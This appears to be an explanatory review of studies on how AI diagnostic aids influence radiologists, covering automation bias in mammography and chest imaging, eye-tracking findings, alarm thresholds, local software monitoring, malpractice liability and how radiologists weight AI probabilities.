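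A label with no score can have the opposite effect. In a chest X-ray experiment reported in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), five radiologists saw the word "Abnormal" on eight healthy scans. The rate of unnecessary follow-up recommendations rose from 51.4% without AI to more than 80% with it. The task and the readers also differed, so this comparison does not prove that scores made the difference. Showing the same false marks with scores to some readers and without scores to others would test this directly.

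Experience is another plausible explanation, since the NHS readers had spent years deciding which ambiguous areas they could safely ignore. But the experiment had no inexperienced group for comparison, and in Cologne even the most experienced radiologists sometimes followed a category that was too high. Taib and colleagues also did not vary the order of the sessions, so neither explanation has been tested directly. Several of these influences could have acted together.

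### What the eye tracker recorded

When people examine an image, their eyes jump from place to place, with brief pauses called fixations. The fixation rate is the number of fixations per second, and the fixation duration is how long each one lasts. A lower rate can mean that the reader is inspecting fewer places, but it does not indicate whether one of those places contains the cancer.

For cancers the program missed, the fixation rate fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second with AI (p = 0.03). Over a 30-second reading, that is about 13 fixations instead of 14. For healthy women with false marks, the duration fell from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds.

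Reports of the study disagree about which cases had shorter fixations. AuntMinnie attributes them to the missed cancers, and Filippo Pesapane writes in AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that readers fixated less often and dwelled for less time on those cases. Taib and colleagues' abstract attributes the shorter fixations to the false-positive cases, as does a passage Hall quotes from their *Radiology* article, which interprets the result as a "quicker, more superficial review" of false-positive marks. The two gaze changes, fewer fixations and shorter ones, therefore occurred in different groups of cases.

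The readers fixated for slightly less time in the false-positive cases but correctly dismissed more of them, so shorter fixations do not always mean worse reading.

The eye-tracking data are compatible with a less thorough search but do not establish it, although Pesapane also writes that they "explained the mechanism" behind the missed cancers. The fixation rate fell by about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. A small change in gaze could still have a large effect if the lost fixations would have landed on the tumour, but an average over the whole reading cannot show whether this happened.

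To explain an omission error, researchers need to know how long the reader looked at the cancer. They usually distinguish three kinds of miss: search errors, in which the reader never looks at the cancer; recognition errors, in which the reader looks too briefly to recognise it; and decision errors, in which the reader looks for longer but judges it harmless. A rise in search errors on unmarked cancers would support Alberdi and colleagues' first explanation, and a rise in decision errors would support their second.

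### Reading time and the number of marks

Median reading time in the NHS experiment was 25 seconds for cases with no visible marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more (p = 0.001), according to AuntMinnie. The extra nine seconds could mean a little over two seconds for each of four marks. But each breast appears in two views, so the program can mark the same suspicious area twice, and four marks may represent only two areas.

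The marks may not have caused all of the extra reading time, because mammograms with several marks probably contain more features that would slow a reader down even without AI. Comparing each reader's times on the same cases with and without AI would help to separate the time spent checking marks from the time added by a difficult image.

The median reading time for unmarked cases was 25 seconds. A quick reading is welcome when the woman is healthy, but an unmarked case can also contain a cancer that the program missed. The median does not show whether readers spent longer on those cancers than on healthy breasts.

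### Where radiologists looked in a Dutch-led experiment

The NHS experiment deliberately included many AI errors. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) instead used eye tracking to study how AI affected reading overall. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, with and without AI. The readers came from ten institutions and had 4 to 32 years of experience, according to HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography*. The program scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100, and the readers could switch its marks on.

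RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) reports that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, but that there was no evidence of a difference in mean sensitivity, specificity or reading time. Both can be true because the researchers measured accuracy with a receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold for calling a case suspicious. The curve improves if a radiologist gives cancers higher suspicion scores and healthy cases lower ones, even if few of those cases cross the threshold for recall. The better curve therefore shows that AI helped the radiologists rank the cases, but it is less certain how many of their recall decisions improved.

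According to *Sharper Screening* (2025), radiologists using AI spent more time examining suspicious regions and less on the rest of the breast. Their visual coverage, the share of the breast their fixations took in, did not change. Overall reading time did not change measurably either, so they seem to have redistributed their attention rather than increased it.

Gommers told RSNA that low scores seemed to reassure radiologists and help them move faster through clearly normal cases, while high scores prompted a second look. If so, the average reading time could stay the same while radiologists spent less time on some examinations and more on others. This is a sensible use of time when the scores are right, but a cancer with a low score, or one outside the marked regions, would also receive less attention. Averages over all 75 cancers cannot show how often that happened.

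Gommers warned about over-reliance but considered the risk of wrong AI information relatively low, because several studies have found AI to be as accurate as radiologists. Equal average accuracy is only partly reassuring, because two readers with 90% sensitivity can miss the same 10% of cancers or entirely different ones, and a program that misses the same cancers as the radiologist offers little protection. Povyakalo and colleagues found such an overlap with much older software, so it would need to be measured again in current programs.

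The timing of the AI output could also affect how readers search. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that the group is running further experiments to compare AI results shown as soon as the case opens with results shown only on request.

### Fewer missed cancers or fewer marks

Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers set thresholds to minimise false negatives, since readers may dismiss false positives. They also warn against increasing the number of marks, because readings with more marks took longer. These aims conflict if manufacturers only lower the threshold, because that also adds marks.

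The number of cancers a program leaves unmarked depends on the threshold for flagging an examination. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports on a study of an American screening population in which a program detected 74.4% of cancers on digital mammograms and flagged 14.0% of examinations when only "elevated risk" counted as positive. When "intermediate risk" also counted, it detected 94.0% of cancers but flagged 41.8% of examinations. If 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, the stricter threshold would miss about 15 cancers and flag 1,400 women, while the looser one would miss about 4 and flag 4,180.

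If readers' sensitivity for cancers the software missed fell by 32 percentage points, as in the NHS experiment, omission errors would lead them to miss about five more cancers per 10,000 women at the stricter threshold and about one more at the looser one. These figures are only illustrative, because the experiment used a different program and specially selected cases. They also leave out the cancers that correct marks would help readers find.

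About one in 560 women with a negative result would have cancer at the stricter threshold, compared with about one in 1,600 at the looser one. With the looser threshold, readers would encounter fewer cancers that the software had missed, but would have even less reason to expect one when no mark appears.

Iris Chen of UCLA and colleagues, who studied the American population, are less worried about this. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), they note that the cancers AI missed were commonly smaller and had not spread microscopically to the lymph nodes. They conclude that radiologists can likely trust low-risk results without harming patients in an annual screening programme. But a small cancer missed in Britain, where women are normally screened every three years, has much longer to grow before the next examination.

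### Checking the software locally

Some of the readers in 2004 seem not to have noticed that the program was missing many more cancers than before. In an editorial on the NHS experiment, quoted by Hall, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that radiologists today who are used to a good program may likewise overlook a change in its performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine. She proposes that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own population.

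In a study by Google, the NHS and Imperial College London, the AI's false-positive results doubled after radiologists began using a different mammography machine, according to the Croatian news report *AI otkriva više slučajeva raka dojke od liječnika, no postoji kvaka* (tportal). A study led by William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute found that a machine's settings also affected both AI and radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*.

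After a software update, a hospital could run the old and new versions on the same archived mammograms and examine every case on which they disagree. This comparison would not reveal problems with a new mammography machine, because the archive contains only images from the old one. To find those, the hospital would need mammograms from the new machine and, eventually, their confirmed outcomes.

A hospital would quickly notice an increase in false marks, since almost all the women in a screening programme are healthy. A fall in sensitivity is much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a drop from 90% to 80%, a hospital would need about 85 cancers, or roughly 14,000 screening examinations if 6 in 1,000 women have cancer. Some of those cancers would be found only months or years later. Smaller hospitals would probably have to pool cases, which would make the set less representative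 of each hospital.

Curated test sets could provide enough cancers sooner. AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases* describes a study in which a program matched the average reader on such a set, with 91% sensitivity to the reader's 90%. The researchers suggested also using test sets to monitor AI after product upgrades. A standard set is convenient for comparing programs, but it cannot replace the local images on which Clauser wants hospitals to test them.

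Testing the software alone would also not show whether radiologists catch its errors. In a second editorial on the NHS experiment, summarised by AuntMinnie, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess argue that evaluation should cover the complete diagnostic system, including the people who use it. A hospital could do this by having its own radiologists read a few dozen cases with and without AI, including cancers that its program is known to have missed.

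## Recorded AI results, follow-up decisions and legal liability

A radiologist who orders another scan after a false mark may believe the mark, or may doubt it but be afraid to overrule it. Two readers in the Munich experiment said they would feel legally bound to follow up a finding they doubted. If the AI result stays in the patient's file and disease later appears in the marked spot, a lawyer can argue that the radiologist ignored a correct warning. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and their colleagues at Brown University have studied how radiologists respond to AI results that will stay on file, and how jurors judge a radiologist who overrules a correct result.

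### Ninety chest X-rays read four times

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues asked six radiologists with 1 to 14 years of experience to read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart. For each X-ray, the radiologists said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had biopsy-confirmed lung cancer, and the other half had no nodule or mass on a recent CT scan.

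The AI results were fake; one of the researchers had chosen "Normal" or "Abnormal" for each image. The result appeared in a corner of the screen, and the experimenter also read it aloud. Of the 90 results, 78 were correct, eight were false positives and four were false negatives. The radiologists believed that they were testing a different program in each AI session, but the results were the same in every session. The researchers excluded one radiologist, who had not fully believed this story and had not noticed whether the results would be saved.

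There were three AI conditions. In one, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI results would be kept. In another, they said the results would be deleted. In the third, they said the results would be kept, and a box outlined the suspicious area on every image labelled "Abnormal". The table shows the error rates on the 12 images with wrong AI results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

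| | No AI | Result kept | Result deleted | Result kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers labelled "Normal" (4): no follow-up recommended | 2.7% (0.4–16.0) | 33.0% (21.5–46.9) | 26.7% (17.7–38.1) | 20.7% (9.4–39.6) |
| Healthy patients labelled "Abnormal" (8): follow-up recommended | 51.4% (19.4–82.3) | 86.0% (67.5–94.8) | 80.5% (59.0–92.2) | 80.5% (52.7–93.8) |

False positives and false negatives were both significantly more common in every AI condition than without AI, except that the increase in false positives with the box was not quite significant (p = 0.052). The paper's abstract lists it as significant. Keeping the results instead of deleting them significantly increased false positives (p = 0.03) but not false negatives (p = 0.13). Adding the box significantly reduced false negatives (p = 0.04) but not false positives (p = 0.19). When the AI results were correct, the radiologists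 were more accurate with them than without.

### How far the differences can be trusted

With five radiologists, the four cancers give only 20 readings per condition and the eight healthy patients give 40. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model, so they convert only approximately into counts. Keeping rather than deleting the results changed the number of false positives by about two readings out of 40, and the box prevented two or three misses out of 20. In a simple paired test, a net difference of two readings cannot give a p value below 0.5, and a difference of three cannot give one below 0.25. The reported values of 0.03 and 0.04 therefore depend heavily on the model. Wrong AI results had a much larger effect, adding about 14 false positives and six misses when results were kept.

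The session without AI always came first. This order probably does not explain the overall effect, because false positives and false negatives both increased. If radiologists had only become more willing to recommend CT, they would have made more false positives but fewer false negatives.

The fixed order is a bigger problem for judging the effect of the boxes, because the condition with boxes always came last. By then, the radiologists had seen every image three times and may have become better at reading them or more sceptical of AI. The four missed cancers also had no box, because the sham program had called them normal, so those images looked the same on screen as in the condition without boxes. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes on other images saved effort, which left the radiologists more energy to search the unmarked ones. That is possible, but practice could have produced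 the same result.

Because cancers made up a large share of the set, the radiologists had good reason to trust an "Abnormal" result, which was correct for 41 of 49 images (84%). If 1% of patients had cancer and the program's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only about 5% of its positive results would be correct. The researchers did not tell the radiologists the share of cancers, but told them that the set was enriched and that all the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75. This information may be one reason why the radiologists recommended CT for about half of the eight healthy patients even without AI.

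Bernstein and colleagues expect wrong AI results to have a larger effect in practice than in their study, partly because they assigned the wrong results to images that radiologists were likely to read correctly. This was true of the four cancers, which the radiologists almost never missed without AI, but not of the eight healthy patients.

### Belief and self-protection

Baird described the radiologist's problem in The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023). Being right in 100 disagreements with AI doesn't help, he said, because the one mistake is in the patient's file. Lawsuits are rare for any single scan but common over a career. Ben Strong, chief medical officer of the American teleradiology company vRad, estimates that an average radiologist faces at least one malpractice claim per 100,000 examinations, or about every seven years,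 according to Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*

A simple calculation shows how a record can change a decision without changing what the radiologist believes. Suppose a radiologist recommends follow-up whenever

probability of disease × cost of missing it > cost of the follow-up.

Suppose a radiologist considers a missed cancer 50 times as bad as a follow-up scan, and so orders the scan whenever the probability of cancer is above 2%. If a recorded AI warning would make a miss twice as bad for her, the threshold drops to 1%. At a probability of 1.5%, she will then order a scan that she would otherwise have considered unnecessary. The numbers are invented, but radiologists have a real incentive to behave this way, since the patient bears most of the burden of an unnecessary scan.

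This incentive is much weaker after a recorded "Normal" result. A radiologist who orders a scan anyway and finds nothing is unlikely to be sued for it, so fear of liability gives little reason not to follow up on a suspicious shadow. The false negatives in the experiment therefore probably had more to do with misplaced reassurance or a less careful search. The Brown Daily Herald reports that saving the AI result led to more errors of both kinds, but only the difference in false positives was significant.

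Even for false positives, keeping the AI results on record accounts for only about a sixth of the total increase in unnecessary recommendations. These rose by about 29 percentage points when the radiologists thought the results would be deleted, and by about 35 when they thought the results would be kept. The share could well be larger in a hospital, because the radiologists in the experiment knew that nobody could sue them.

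The yes-or-no answers about follow-up cannot show what the radiologists believed. To find out, researchers could ask each radiologist for a private estimate of the probability of cancer, then for a recommendation. They would randomly vary whether an AI result appears and whether it will be kept. If the AI result changes beliefs, the estimates will rise whether or not the result is kept. If radiologists are protecting themselves, they will recommend more follow-up at the same estimated probability when the result is kept. Paying them for accurate estimates would discourage them from exaggerating their suspicion to justify a cautious recommendation. The researchers could also give radiologists a reason to care about the record by announcing that senior colleagues will review each radiologist's errors alongside the AI results.

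*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* recorded suspicion and follow-up recommendations separately. The residents' suspicion and recommendations rose together, which suggests that their beliefs changed, but the researchers did not vary whether the AI's marks would stay on file.

### Keeping or deleting the results

Radiologists worried about recorded marks long before the current generation of AI. In *Legal Ramifications of Computer Aided Detection in Mammography*, Mezrich and Siegel (2013) surveyed readers of two breast-imaging and radiology websites about computer-aided detection. Of the 45 respondents, 91.1% always used it in screening, but 71.1% rarely or never archived its marks. Most (82.2%) feared that archived marks could lead to more lawsuits or greater liability. The sample was too small and self-selected to show how common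 these views were among American radiologists.

In Diagnostic Imaging's *The State of CAD for Mammography*, Siegel warns that deleting the marks could also be a mistake because it may count as spoliation, the destruction of evidence. Mezrich and Siegel ask whether a court should decide in favour of an injured patient if the marks have been deleted.

Deleting recorded results also cannot keep software evidence out of a trial, because an expert can analyse the stored images years later. Ridley's *CAD results as evidence in Ohio trial may open door* describes a case in which this happened. A radiologist read a woman's 1998 mammogram as normal, and she sued after doctors found a 4.8 cm breast cancer that had spread to 17 of the 19 lymph nodes examined. A defence expert digitised the films and ran detection software on them, which marked nothing in either breast. The jury unanimously sided with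 the radiologist, and an appeals court ruled that the trial judge had been right to admit the software results. This evidence helped the defence, but Mezrich and Siegel worried that later, better software could equally show that a missed cancer had been detectable.

British professional guidance is moving towards keeping AI results. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a draft for consultation, would have hospitals send AI findings to the image archive and store detected abnormalities in the radiology information system. Radiologists would remain legally responsible for the interpretation whether or not they used AI. In the American College of Radiology's *ACR Bulletin*, radiologists from Emory University ask whether results that a radiologist considers wrong belong in the medical record,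 and whether patients and their doctors should receive them "just in case".

Hospitals have good reason to keep records of these disagreements, which can reveal that a program has started to fail. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reports on a discussion at the European Congress of Radiology about a pilot project that would let radiologists reject AI findings within the image archive. These rejections could help manufacturers and hospitals monitor the software. Some in the audience feared that a rejection could later be used against them. If that fear leads radiologists to accept doubtful findings, the hospital will record too few disagreements, and its software will look better than it is.

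Overruling a CAD mark is not negligent in itself. Most marks are false, and Diagnostic Imaging's *Ignoring breast CAD findings need not breach standard of care* reports researchers' conclusion that radiologists may disregard marks on areas that experienced readers judge benign or normal. However, a jury hears about a mark only after the patient has been harmed.

### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

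The Brown group tested what jurors make of such cases in an experiment published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Each participant saw one of five versions of the case. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient or the patient's family:

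| | Brain bleed (652 participants) | Cancer (682 participants) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, error rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, error rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants were significantly more likely to blame the radiologist for missing the bleed when the AI had found it than when there was no AI (p = 0.01). When the AI had missed it too, they were not significantly less likely to blame the radiologist than when there was no AI (p = 0.33). A recorded AI result therefore seems to expose radiologists to more blame when they overrule it without offering much protection when they agree with it.

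Participants blamed the radiologist less when they were told how often the AI was wrong. The disclosed false discovery rate (the share of positive results that are false) was 50%, and the false omission rate (the share of negative results that are false) was 1%. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI is perfect until they learn its error rates. Disclosure had less effect in the cancer case. When the AI had found the cancer, disclosure lowered the share of participants siding with the patient's family by only 5.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance if the five groups were about equal in size.

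A false discovery rate of 50% would be low for many programs. For aneurysm software used in the general population, the Munich calculation implies a rate of about 90%, which might make jurors even more forgiving. Under the British draft guidance, manufacturers would instead declare sensitivity and specificity, which could mislead a jury because neither shows how many positive results are false.

### Reading once or twice

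In March 2026, Bernstein, Baird and colleagues published a follow-up experiment in Nature Health. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. Before giving a drug that dissolves clots but can worsen bleeding, the doctor ordered a CT scan of the head. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The drug then worsened the bleeding and left the patient with irreversible brain damage.

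AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports how participants judged a radiologist in two versions of a story. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it once without AI and again after the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. In the single-reading version, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the two-reading version. The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33 calculated from these counts.

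The researchers infer that a second reading can offset the penalty for overruling a correct AI result. Part of the evidence is that 52.9% of participants sided with the patient here, close to the 56.3% who did so in the earlier experiment when there was no AI. That comparison is less secure than the one between the two versions, because it uses participants from different experiments. However, the figures for a single reading after an AI flag were similar, at 72.9% and 74.7%, so the two groups probably had similar views.

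It is less clear why the second reading helped. Carey suggests that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the machine, but this hardly fits, because the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions. Participants may have valued an opinion formed without AI, or just the extra care. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the radiologist who read twice also did the first reading without AI. A third version, in which the radiologist reads twice after seeing the AI's flag, would help separate them.

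Real jurors also hear from expert witnesses, deliberate together and often see the scan. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to excuse a miss once someone has pointed out the abnormality, and names hindsight bias as a major influence on such judgments. Seeing the AI's mark on a scan might make jurors harsher than reading a written story does. In the experiment, the AI always flagged the bleed correctly, so the results do not show whether reading the scan twice would protect a radiologist when the AI had missed the bleed too.

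Jurors may judge treatment advice differently from image reading. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment recommendation and the patient was harmed. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that they found potential jurors surprisingly favourable to the use of AI.

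### The time cost of the legally safer reading

In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that reading twice takes longer but should lower liability when a radiologist misses something, and that each practice has to weigh the added time against the lower liability. The Munich readers saved 24% of their time by looking at the AI marks first, but this method is close to the single reading that the mock jurors judged more harshly. The Munich readers averaged 179 seconds per scan without AI, so spending a hypothetical 20 seconds on the marks afterward would have brought the total to 199 seconds, an increase of 11%.

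Reading twice may also help the radiologist's legal defence more than it helps the patient. Bernstein and colleagues expect reading twice to reduce automation bias, but in the Milan mammography experiment, radiologists often abandoned a correct first opinion after seeing a wrong AI suggestion.

vRad uses AI in a way that limits the extra time. According to Carey, the company runs its software only after the radiologist has signed the report, and checks with the help of language models whether the report mentions what the AI found. If the two differ, a second radiologist reviews the case and can return it to the first, who decides whether to change the report. Only the disagreements then need another reading. But a radiologist who keeps the original report after such a review, and turns out to be wrong, has overruled both the software and a colleague, and the Brown experiments did not test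 how jurors would judge that.

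## A large chest X-ray experiment in which radiologists underused AI

The radiologists in the Brown chest X-ray experiment gave only yes-or-no answers about follow-up. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper first released in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists for probabilities instead. AI did not make these radiologists more accurate on average, although its predictions were better than most of theirs. The researchers conclude that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and double-counted some evidence, because they and the AI had drawn it from the same image.

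### What the radiologists saw and reported

Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. About 60% had used AI tools before. They read chest X-rays of past Stanford patients, 324 in all, under four conditions: the image alone, the image with AI predictions, the image with the patient's clinical history, and all three together. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used.

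The AI was CheXpert, a research program trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each finding it covered, without marking the image or suggesting a category. The radiologists used a slider to give their own probability for each finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Beforehand, they read about the program's accuracy and saw 50 example X-rays with its predictions. All the wrong predictions were the program's own rather than errors planted by the researchers.

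Five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York supplied the reference standard. A finding counted as present if the average probability they assigned to it was above 50%. Most of the findings have no definitive test, so "accuracy" here means agreement with this panel.

The experiment combined three designs. In the largest, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases once, 15 under each of four conditions. The 33 radiologists in Vietnam read 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. The remaining 35 read 50 cases first without AI and then with it. The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity, in which something other than air fills part of the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

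### How an ideal reader would combine the two opinions

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who follows Bayes' rule:

odds after seeing the AI result = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio of an AI result is how common that result is among patients with the disease divided by how common it is among patients without it. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of pneumonia at 20%, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. If the AI result has a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds rise to 0.25 × 4 = 1, or a probability of 50%.

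To describe real readers, the researchers gave each source a weight:

log(reported odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds).

For the ideal reader, b and d are both 1. Agarwal and colleagues use "automation neglect" for a b smaller than d, and "automation bias" for a b larger than d. If the radiologist in the example gives her own opinion full weight but the AI only a quarter (b = 0.25), she multiplies her odds by 4^0.25 ≈ 1.4 and reports about 26% instead of 50%. These weights are averages, so a radiologist who generally neglects the AI can still follow it in a case where her own reading was better, which is automation bias in the usual sense.

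The second mistake, which the researchers call signal dependence neglect, is to treat the AI's result as independent of the radiologist's own reading. A hazy patch that makes her suspicious probably also raises the AI's score. She should therefore ask how much more common the AI's result is in patients with pneumonia than in patients without it, among those whose X-rays look equally suspicious to her. If it is only 1.5 times as common, the correct odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, a probability of 27%. If she uses the full ratio of 4, she counts the patch twice and arrives at 50%.

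Treating the AI's score as independent evidence can even move a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have an airspace opacity and the AI gives one patient a probability of 30%. Taken alone, that score should make a radiologist more suspicious. But if she sees what looks like an obvious opacity and puts the probability at 80%, the AI's 30% is surprisingly low and should make her less sure. If she treats the score as independent of her own reading, she will become more sure instead.

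### Accuracy and time per case

The AI had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve of 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. This was better than 78% of the radiologists. Optimally combining the AI's prediction with a radiologist's would have raised the area to 0.88.

When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by about 18%. But on average, their probabilities did not move closer to the panel's verdict. The average distance from the verdict was 22.6 percentage points without AI and an estimated 0.3 points higher with it. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for this change from a fall of about 0.5 points to a rise of about 1.1. Clinical history reduced the distance by 0.9 points.

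AI also lengthened the average reading by 4%, from 154 seconds to about 160, whereas it cut the Munich readers' time by 24%. The form of the output may explain much of this difference. A mark on an artery shows radiologists where to look, but a probability for the whole image doesn't shorten the search and gives them more numbers to read. The radiologists in this experiment also spent part of each reading entering probabilities for a long list of findings, which AI could hardly speed up.

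The average combines opposite effects. The radiologists' assessments moved closer to the panel's when the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, but further away when it gave a probability of roughly 20% to 60%. Few cases had higher probabilities, so the effect there is uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist ignored the overlap between her own evidence and the AI's. Changes are in percentage points, and a negative number means AI brought the reading closer to the panel's.

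| If the reader ignored the overlap, she would | Share of readings | Observed change | Change for an ideal reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| move in the right direction, but not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| move in the right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| move in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

The observed changes nearly cancel out when weighted by their shares, while the ideal reader would have ended up almost 8 points closer to the panel.

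Regression to the mean probably exaggerates the contrast between the rows, because the sorting depends on what each radiologist reported without AI. The same problem affects the paper's finding that AI helped radiologists who were unsure on their own and harmed those who were confident that a finding was absent. The harm from intermediate AI scores is a more reliable result, because it comes from sorting by the AI's score, which is the same in both readings.

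### How firm the evidence of neglect is

In the model that fitted best, the radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own opinion a weight of 0.88, and they ignored the overlap between the two. Ignoring this overlap alone would have made AI less helpful but never harmful, so it cannot explain why intermediate AI scores made readings worse. The researchers had registered their main comparisons in advance, but not this model.

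They also considered whether fear of liability might make radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower one. The data do not fit this, because the radiologists lowered their own estimates when the AI gave a finding a very low probability.

The low weight on the AI is less certain than it looks because it depends on taking the radiologists' probabilities literally. Their estimates averaged 23% for findings that the panel considered present in about 15% of cases. When Agarwal and colleagues first corrected the unaided reports for such errors, the weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own opinion. This suggests that the radiologists were too cautious with both sources, and hardly more so with the AI. The version that ignores the overlap still fitted best, but every version fitted much worse than before the correction.

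The ideal reader also knows how the AI's scores relate to the panel's verdicts, which the radiologists did not. In the largest design, the scores averaged about 31%, roughly twice the share of findings that the panel considered present. A radiologist who took a score of 40% literally would often have become too suspicious, and the instructions had encouraged her to read the scores as ordinary probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood the AI. The distinction matters because a manufacturer could fix misleading scores without retraining radiologists.

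The AI's lead over the radiologists also depends on the panel. When the researchers used the average opinion of the other participants as the reference, the AI did better than only 43% to 48% of the radiologists, and seeing its predictions made radiologists slightly less accurate. AI assistance did not have a large benefit under any of the alternative references.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend that the AI alone decide the cases in which it is confident, and that radiologists read most of the others without seeing its output. Assisted reading was best in few cases, because the AI alone did better than assisted radiologists when it was confident, and unaided radiologists did better when it was not. This recommendation assumes that radiologists would keep using AI as they did in the experiment. If they made ideal use of its output, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI.

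### Who benefited from AI

48% of the radiologists became more accurate on the two main findings with AI. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* describes a second analysis by the same research group, which Nature Medicine published in 2024. The analysis covered 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings, and measured how far each radiologist's probability was from the panel's average.

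The researchers tested three characteristics that a hospital might use to decide who should get AI: years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. None of them predicted who would benefit. The researchers also used all three together to divide 136 radiologists into a group expected to benefit more, which improved by 0.07 points, and a group expected to benefit less, which improved by 0.09. A perfect predictor would have separated radiologists who improved by 0.47 points from others who got worse by 0.36.

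The confidence interval for each group's improvement is about ±0.3 points, so the analysis could have missed a difference between groups perhaps half as large as a perfect predictor would find. But it does rule out experience as a good predictor of who benefited in this experiment.

Accuracy without AI did not reliably predict the benefit either. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain far more from AI when unaided accuracy and improvement were measured on the same cases. But with this method, a radiologist who happens to do badly without AI looks both less skilled and more improved. When the researchers measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another, the association was no longer significant. Smaller studies that report the largest gains among the weakest readers need the same check.

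Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists and got a somewhat different result. He counted every probability above 50% as a diagnosis and found that accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. He also measured calibration, or how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches her accuracy. Among radiologists with similar calibration, those who were less accurate alone gained more from AI (p = 0.005). Among those with similar accuracy, the better calibrated gained more (p = 0.026). This makes sense, since a radiologist who knows how often she is wrong can better judge when to take advice.

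The result is still tentative. Neither association was significant among the 140 radiologists whom Martin took from a list supplied with the earlier analysis, and two other measures of confidence did not significantly predict the gain. His measure of accuracy also favors radiologists who report few findings. The panel judged only about 6% of the possible findings to be present, so a radiologist who always answered "absent" would have been right about 94% of the time. The small rise with AI may therefore come more from fewer false alarms than from better detection.

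### The size and direction of the AI's errors

The AI's accuracy predicted its effect much better than any characteristic of the radiologist did. The table is based on the analysis of 140 radiologists, with all 15 findings combined.

| Distance between the AI's probability and the panel's, in points | Change in the radiologists' accuracy with AI, in points |
|---|---|
| Under 20 | +0.7 |
| 20 to 40 | −1.5 |
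| 40 to 60 | −3.6 |
| 60 to 80 | −6.6 |
| Over 80 | −16.8 |

The last row is based on only 371 assessments, and its 95% confidence interval is −24.3 to −9.4. In all 371, the AI had reported a high probability for a finding that the panel considered almost certainly absent.

A loss of 17 points when the AI was wrong by more than 80 suggests that the radiologists moved roughly a fifth of the way towards its prediction. Overall, the gap between their predictions and the AI's also shrank by about a fifth. They therefore seem to have discounted the AI about as much when it was badly wrong as when it was right. Their caution limited the damage from its errors, but this does not show that they recognised those errors.

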